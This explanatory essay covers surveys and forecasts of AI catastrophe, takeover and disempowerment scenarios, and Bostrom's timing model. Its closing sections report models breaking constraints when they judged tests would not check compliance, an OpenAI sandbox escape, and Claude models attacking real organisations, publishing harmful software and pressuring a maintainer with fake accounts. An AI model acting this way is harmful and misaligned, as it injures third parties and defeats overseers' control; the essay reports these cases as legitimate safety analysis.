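Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered two questions about disaster. For the first, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and a minority who gave much higher figures raised the mean to 9%. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.

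Each person then got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for losing control is twice as high as the median for all of them. Most of this gap arises because people tend to answer in round numbers. When the share answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, although opinion has hardly changed.

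It isn't clear how much of this probability is for extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey acknowledges that respondents may have had other catastrophes in mind, and that some said so in comments. Most respondents also didn't seem to be thinking of a power-seeking AI like Omohundro's chess robot. The survey listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not.

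### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their figures. This was more demanding than a survey, which takes respondents a quarter of an hour and never requires them to defend an answer.

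The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give the median forecasts on AI. In these forecasts, a "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction" leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
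| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The 3% is not directly comparable with the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, which also covered disempowerment and mostly set no deadline.

The superforecasters and the AI experts disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do, rather than when it would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold.

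Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. In support of the second explanation, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

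Participants gave more mundane explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled working with about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to discuss the disagreements by voice call. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes existential risk seriously.

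The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The groups were closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute between these participants was about how soon AI could cause severe harm.

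### What had come true by 2025

By mid-2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Averaged over this and three other tests of AI, the experts had given 24.6% to what actually happened and the superforecasters 9.7%. (A year later, several systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad.)

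The four tests are limited evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction, because all four depend on the same underlying progress. Anyone who underestimated that progress would have missed on all four, so those misses count for less than four independent mistakes. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, although taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

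The institute also found no correlation between how accurate people were and how much existential risk they saw. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its risks, which makes this result less surprising. If worried and unworried people make similar predictions for 2025, the events of 2025 can't show which of them is right about 2100. The check does undermine any argument for low risk that relies on AI progressing slowly.

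### Who answers, and what the questions assume

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have focused on the people who did not respond. In 2023, only 15% of those contacted responded. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The headline that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% risk strictly applies only to those who responded.

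AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, which means few people can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. It also reports that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, so campaigners for AI safety can't be the cause of that figure.

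This answers the worry about campaigners well, but the worry about missing sceptics less well. At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American scientific society for AI, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to answer (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He was not alone, as 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them had put the risk at zero, about 49% of the enlarged group would still have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, down from 58%. Their answers therefore could not have changed the result much, but those of the thousands who never opened the survey could have.

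Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey by Grace and colleagues because she gets too much email, and she suspected that junior people were more likely to respond. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to people's answers about extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Comparing the answers of people who were invited can't show how researchers from those conferences would have answered.

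Dietterich complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. He is right that the question on long-run outcomes does this. Someone who sees a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, would have to answer 10%, although their overall estimate is 5%. But the three questions in the table above contain no such assumption, and their medians were just as high. Questions can also suggest an idea without assuming it. On this point, AI Impacts notes that half the respondents were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction.

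Another critic, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that organisations linked to effective altruism had helped to fund the survey. AI Impacts answers that such funding is easy to find and that it used much of the money to pay respondents, in order to reduce bias.

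The most worrying evidence that wording affects answers comes from a different survey, in which the tournament's organisers asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. They gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others'. A full six orders of magnitude separates 5% from 1 in 20 million.

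AI Impacts doubts that its respondents would behave this way. Many of them gave 10% or more, which would be an odd answer from someone who thought the chance was one in millions, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. Both points are reasonable, but a test would require asking AI researchers the question in both forms.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and the survey hardly allowed for one. AI Impacts asked respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) for their "current best guesses" and told them to expect to finish in about 15 minutes. It agrees that the answers are rough and that nobody should rely on the exact numbers, but defends them as evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Rough guesses are enough for that purpose, because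 more than a thousand of the people who build these systems gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%.

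## The range of long-run outcomes described since 2014

The AI Impacts survey covered extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Since 2014, many writers have described long-run scenarios, some ending in disaster and others in something close to paradise. The writers disagree on whether the change is sudden or gradual, whether one power comes to dominate or many survive, who is in control at the end, and whether the result is good for everyone who matters morally.

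Policy researchers use similar questions. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, bases its scenarios on how fast AI advances and how concentrated power becomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies risks by whether anyone intended the harm and whether one AI or many caused it.

### One dominant power or many

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* linked how fast AI goes from human level to superintelligence with who ends up dominant. Suppose the leading project is a year ahead of its nearest rival. If the transition takes a month, the leader finishes eleven months before the rival starts. If it takes ten years, the rival is close behind throughout. Bostrom thought a fast transition could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world. The project could then set up a "singleton",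 a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, so it isn't necessarily bad. The book's best-known scenarios are bad because they combine a singleton with the power-seeking argument and a badly chosen goal. But Bostrom didn't think a world of many powers was safe either. If anyone can copy a digital worker cheaply, wages could fall below what a human needs to live on, leaving people without investments dependent on charity. Competition might also favour efficient minds that feel nothing. He used the phrase "Disneyland without children" for the extreme case, a society with marvellous technology and nobody to enjoy it.

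The single-power scenario assumes that the leading developer's advantage lasts longer than the rise to superintelligence. Bostrom (2026) says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months. If that remains true, a lasting singleton would require either a very fast rise or some political step, such as a government merging the leading projects.

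In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020, drafted by 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what a good policy would have to secure, without choosing a political ideology. They looked for ways superintelligence should shift people's priorities, whatever their current priorities. For example, if machines were about to do nearly all paid work, someone who now gives economic equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and someone who gives it 8 might both have reason to raise the number.

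Bostrom and colleagues grouped the results under four headings. Efficiency means not wasting the enormous gains or destroying the world through accident or rivalry. Allocation is about who gets the gains, and population is about how many new minds there should be and how people treat them. Process is about making decisions wisely and quickly enough. These aims can conflict. To prevent a disastrous arms race, they suggest that it might be better to let some actor gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to stabilise the world, but the same advantage would let that actor take everything.

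### AI 2027 and the seizure of power

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a sudden transition to superintelligence. A fictional American company automates its own AI research while China races to catch up, and an intelligence explosion follows within about a year. The story splits after the company finds evidence that its best system is working against it.

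In one ending, the company carries on, and the American and Chinese systems agree to build a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company stops, builds a more trustworthy system and wins the race, leaving a small committee of officials and executives in control of the most powerful technology in history.

The scenario depends on AI researchers improving AI faster than the work gets harder, and on training that leaves a system with goals its makers didn't intend. It would look much less likely if AI took over most programming but research barely sped up. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed supports the first assumption, while the failure of AI agents to match a recent human invention counts against full automation arriving soon. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario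 correctly predicted the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. That is a success, but people who expect no intelligence explosion could have made the same prediction.

The committee ending could happen even if AI systems are obedient. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the oldest checks on tyranny. Someone who wants to seize a country needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replace them might not refuse. A head of state could openly demand systems loyal to one person, a company insider could train a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys, or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves.

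This scenario assumes that alignment works well enough for the machines to obey whoever seizes power. Better alignment could therefore reduce the risk of a machine takeover without reducing this one. Political and technical evidence against the scenario would include armed forces that buy from several independent suppliers, auditors who can reliably find hidden loyalties, and systems that refuse illegal orders whoever gives them.

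### Losing control a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which people lose power without anyone seizing it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of national output. A person can buy a coffee because their work is worth something to somebody else, and farmers and baristas supply the coffee for the same reason.

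If AI does the work better than people, wages stop being most people's main source of income. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for jobs that AI may soon take, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and companies can spend those profits on influencing the state. People may notice all this and still fail to stop it, because each institution they would use to protect another is under the same pressure.

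Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, for example, the economy might grow tenfold while the share that people direct falls from all of it to a fifth. People would be twice as rich, but four-fifths of production would serve purposes they hadn't chosen. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even though measured output is high.

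The key assumption is that institutions stop serving people once the institutions no longer need them. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough test, since their governments rely less on taxing workers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the economic conditions that favoured them. However, Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and a state run by AI might not.

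Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also argues that a catastrophe doesn't have to come from one decisive event. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. In her example, set in 2040, fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. For instance, a government that nobody believes can't easily organise people during a blackout.

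Of the two gradual scenarios, Kasirzadeh's ends with society breaking down, whereas the society in *Gradual Disempowerment* could keep running smoothly while disregarding people. Her scenario assumes that damage builds up faster than people repair it. If countries recovered faster from each large AI-enabled attack, that would be evidence against her scenario. It also requires the collapse to be permanent, which is a strong assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even an unprecedented disaster leaves scattered populations, some of which may be able to adapt and rebuild.

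In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to replace them soon may organise, strike or vote against it long before it does. Jedlička calls a rupture caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from it as well as from the technology itself.

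The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and in her account citizens resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would coordinate to stop the process. But neither paper shows that resistance would usually fail, and Jedlička is right that history contains many reversals. Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safer, since a frightened public might also support a strongman or a war.

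### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the frame these scenarios share. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar speed, because building useful products with a new method takes much longer than inventing it, and getting organisations to change takes longer still.

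Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the term "superintelligence" treats intelligence as a single scale on which machines can far exceed people. People run the planet using not only their brains but also tools and institutions, both of which AI adds to. In some tasks, AI may not be able to do much better than people because the world is too unpredictable. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect much human work to become the work of supervising AI.

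These predictions make the view testable. An AI that beat the best forecasting teams by a wide margin, year after year, would be strong evidence against it. So would businesses handing over important decisions to AI as fast as new models appeared. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues that adoption might be that fast because a sufficiently capable AI could install itself and train the staff, whereas a company adopting computers had to hire specialists to install them. He considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a longer delay.

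The slow spread of past technologies is good evidence about AI that people have to fit into their organisations, but weaker evidence about AI that can do that work itself. It is also little evidence about what happens inside an AI laboratory, which can use its own systems immediately. A slow transition isn't necessarily safe either, since gradual disempowerment could also take decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge throughout, and they would rather make society resilient than restrict the technology to a few actors.

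### What would count as a good outcome

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any real influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it. People might still live long and comfortable lives, roughly as a well-kept pet does. On this view, the loss is existential because nobody can reverse it, so delegating work to machines doesn't amount to disempowerment as long as people can take the work back.

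A hedonist might not mind if humans were kept comfortable but had no influence. If pleasure is all that matters, humans would lose only some protection against their keepers changing their minds. Most people seem to want more than comfort, but forecasting can't settle how much control they need for a good life, because that depends on values.

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* assumes the best case, in which AI is safe, governments are decent and everyone shares the wealth, and asks what people would then do all day. Machines would do all the paid work, and other activities could lose their practical purpose too. There would be no practical need to exercise if a pill kept you fit, or to pick out a present for a friend if a machine could choose a better one. Parents might even find that a robot looked after their children better than they did.

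Bostrom thinks several things of value would survive. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball with a stick instead of carrying it to the hole. Some real purposes would also remain because people care who does certain things. A friend might want you to sing at her wedding even if someone else could sing better.

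The argument relies on the assumption that a person can live a good life without being needed for anything practical. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that most readers will react to these futures with something closer to "yuck". That reaction is worth taking seriously, but it comes from people who have always lived with scarcity, and for whom a life without useful work usually means unemployment or illness. If people with money, health and friends reliably found lives without useful work empty, that would be stronger evidence against the book.

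### Digital minds

Computer systems, like people, might have lives that can go well or badly. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) define a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. In February and March 2025, they asked 67 people for forecasts: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no particular expertise. The questions covered only digital minds with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more.

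| Question | Median answer |
| --- | --- |
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Somebody will create one at some point | 73% |
| By 2030 | 20% |
| By 2040 | 40% |
| By 2050 | 50% |
| By 2100 | 65% |

For some later questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent expected digital minds to have as much combined capacity for welfare as a billion people within five years. Respondents disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good overall, but leaned slightly towards yes. They expected the public to underestimate how much these minds could feel. Opinions on a ban on creating them until 2040 were mixed and slightly favourable.

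Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. They cite a larger and more representative survey in which AI researchers and the American public also gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance. The agreement makes the date less likely to be a quirk of the sample, but it doesn't show that either group is right, because there is no generally accepted test for consciousness in machines.

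These forecasts could change how almost every scenario is judged. A future that is wonderful for eight billion people might be terrible overall if it depends on the labour of a trillion suffering machines. If those machines feel nothing, giving them the vote or a share of the wealth could leave people much worse off without benefiting anyone. Caviola and Saad's respondents also disagreed about whether protecting people from AI would help or harm digital minds. Constant monitoring and forced shutdown are sensible precautions with a dangerous tool, but would be harsh treatment if the AI were a person.

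### The cost of waiting

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence because of these dangers would also have victims, since about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that it might cure. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, raises average life expectancy if

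(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Few people would take such a gamble if they could make it safer by waiting, so Bostrom then lets safety improve with time. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the fraction in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is optimal under the model. The table shows the delays the formula gives.

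| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When safety work progresses very slowly, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay, and when it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers build a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, strengthen authoritarian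 controls, or become a permanent ban.

The model counts only people who are alive now. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the question in terms of reducing existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done". The omission greatly changes the optimal wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, instead weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity. If those threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year (an invented figure) and AI carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, humanity's chance of surviving is highest after a wait of about 29 years. Bostrom's formula gives eight months for the same AI risk and rate of progress.

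Averages also don't show who bears the risk. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. He also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have, but with the curve he uses, the 97% limit in the simple comparison falls only to about 93%.

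Häggström objects that most people would reject such a gamble, and that Bostrom says nothing about asking them. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This is the strongest objection, because the surgery comparison depends on consent. A surgeon may operate on a patient who accepts a high risk, but may not operate on people without their consent, even if doing so would raise their average life expectancy.

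### A plan to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it would like to see happen. *AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and describes how the United States and China could delay it by ten years. Kokotajlo told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

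Under the plan, called Plan A, the two governments take joint control of new computer chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the greatest human experts, and set billions of copies to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Around 2040, if the results are good enough, people hand some final powers to AI, including a veto over launching nuclear weapons, but continue to make ordinary policy themselves.

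The paper argues against waiting much longer than that. Arms treaties tend to break down after a few decades, and the hidden 1.5% of chips might let a cheater catch up after ten years or more. Better chips and methods would also eventually let small groups build dangerous systems.

Plan A conflicts with Bostrom's advice less than it seems to, even though about 620 million people would die in ten years at today's death rate. Both put most of the waiting late, when researchers have very capable systems to study. Plan A also predicts that those systems will cure diseases during the pause, and Bostrom accepts that better medicine makes waiting less harmful. He calculates that if deaths from ageing were about to fall by 90%, waiting 50 years could do no more harm than waiting less than ten does now. The main disagreement is about whether AI just below superintelligence can deliver most of the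 medical benefits with little of the danger.

Whether China would agree is a separate problem. Alexander argues that it might, because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race. In between, there are cases where each will pause only if it trusts the other to, and cases where the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The laggard may thus want a tie that somebody enforces and still cheat on one that nobody does, which is why the inspections matter so much. (Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.)

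Readers of the plan objected that if somebody discovers a much more efficient way to train AI, the training might run on hardware too modest to track. Inspections can't fully solve this problem. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A includes measures to slow such discoveries, and conceded that "Plan S", a much longer halt, might be better still. Another reader doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

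Plan A also overlaps with two of the other scenarios. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would support everyone else with a dividend, which Alexander puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035. Even with payments this large, people would depend on states that no longer needed their labour, which is how gradual disempowerment begins. Plan A relies on trustworthy AI advisers to keep voters well informed and politics healthy. If the billions of confined systems turn out to be digital minds, confining them could be the plan's greatest wrong, even though it is also the plan's safest part.

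### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Sudden or gradual | One power or many | In control at the end | Good for all who matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's singleton with a bad goal (2014) | Sudden | One | An AI | No |
| Bostrom's world of many powers (2014) | Either | Many | Owners of capital, or competition itself | Doubtful; perhaps nobody is left to benefit |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Sudden | Two, then one | An AI | No |
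| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Sudden | A few | A small committee | Depends on the committee |
| AI-enabled coup | Either | One | A person or small group | Unlikely |
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual | Many | No one in particular | No, even if people are rich |
| Accumulative risk | Gradual, then a collapse | Many | No one | No |
| AI as normal technology | Gradual | Many | People | Mixed, as with earlier technologies |
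| *Deep Utopia* | Not specified | Not specified | Decent institutions, by assumption | Yes, if life without practical need can be good |
| Plan A | Gradual until about 2040 | Many, under a joint agreement | People, with an AI veto on some powers | Probably for people; unknown for digital minds |

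## What language models have shown about the early assumptions

Writers on superintelligence and on machine ethics both expected that somebody would have to write down a machine's goals, or its moral theory, before it could act on them. Developers of language models instead start by training a network to predict text, most of it written by people, and the network learns how people talk about promises, cruelty and fairness. They train it towards particular goals afterwards. A model can therefore use the word "harm" much as people do before anyone asks it to avoid harm, whereas the Golem Genie needed a definition of every word.

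### Principles in plain English

Developers can now write instructions that no earlier machine could have followed. The AI company Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, a long document that explains in ordinary English how Claude should behave and why. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle, and rewrites it. The model also compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and developers use the comparisons to train it further. The January 2026 constitution has a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make biological weapons, but it mostly explains considerations for Claude to weigh. It gives high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Its guidance also includes "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed", a line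 quoted by cheema (2026) in the LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

Training Claude with a constitution most resembles the hybrid designs of earlier machine ethics. A model learns most of its moral knowledge bottom-up, from text, and the constitution adds principles from the top down. The principles can outweigh one another, as Ross's duties do in MedEthEx. But MedEthEx had only 18 possible cases, so its makers could check what the rule recommended in each. Nobody can identify a language model's principles by reading its billions of parameters, or list all the situations in which it will be used. Anthropic can publish the principles, but it has to run tests to find out how closely Claude follows them.

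### Knowing a moral reason and acting on it

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that systems built on language models lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. They meant "language agents", programs that use a language model to plan and act, and that store their goals and plans as readable sentences. People can give such an agent a goal in English instead of a formula with loopholes, and can read its plans. The agent can also use common sense in situations its designers did not foresee. Thorstad writes that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini stress that models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded request.

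They are right about the danger of literalness, as GPT-4o's refusal to give everybody tumours suggests.

Models also do well when people judge their moral reasoning directly. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of the comparative moral Turing test that Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed in 2000. Without knowing the source of each, a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral judgments written by people and by GPT-4, a far weaker model than those of late 2026. They rated GPT-4's judgments higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. The participants did better than chance when they were then asked to pick out the computer's answers, possibly because those answers seemed too good.

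But the participants were rating GPT-4's writing, not its actions. A system can state a moral reason without being motivated by it, like Dung's professor of ethics. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic recalls a similar case in which Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to engage in it during a simulated business exercise.

For the same assessment, researchers searched training records for cases where a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion, and then broke the constraint. They flagged between about 2% and 4% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In 42% of the episodes flagged in Claude Mythos 5's training, the model decided that the tests wouldn't check whether it had complied. Most of these constraints were ordinary instructions, such as not restarting a program, so the figures are only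 weak evidence about morality, but they show that a model can understand a rule and still find a reason to break it.

### Models that entered real systems

More serious cases became public in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during security exercises.

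The September assessment added a fourth Claude incident and looked for causes. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

Anthropic found two faults. One was *biased reasoning*, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the model to carry on. The other was *recklessness*, a readiness to keep working on the task even when this could hurt someone. The three incidents it studied in depth went differently:

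- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted it from points in the record with clearer signs that the environment was real. It admitted possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, which saw each piece of evidence in isolation, were much more likely to recognise a real system.
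- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped at once. This may have been luck, because in most reruns it continued.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because it had the same name as the fictional one. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

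The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in July during its own testing of Mythos 5, for which the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to AISI (2026), nobody suffered real-world harm.

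AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation and questioned the model about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies. This is the closest test so far of the reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, and it supports the reply. The model's answers about harm were a poor guide to what it would do, but the study doesn't settle whether it was indifferent to the harm or just failed to apply what it knew while focused on a long task.

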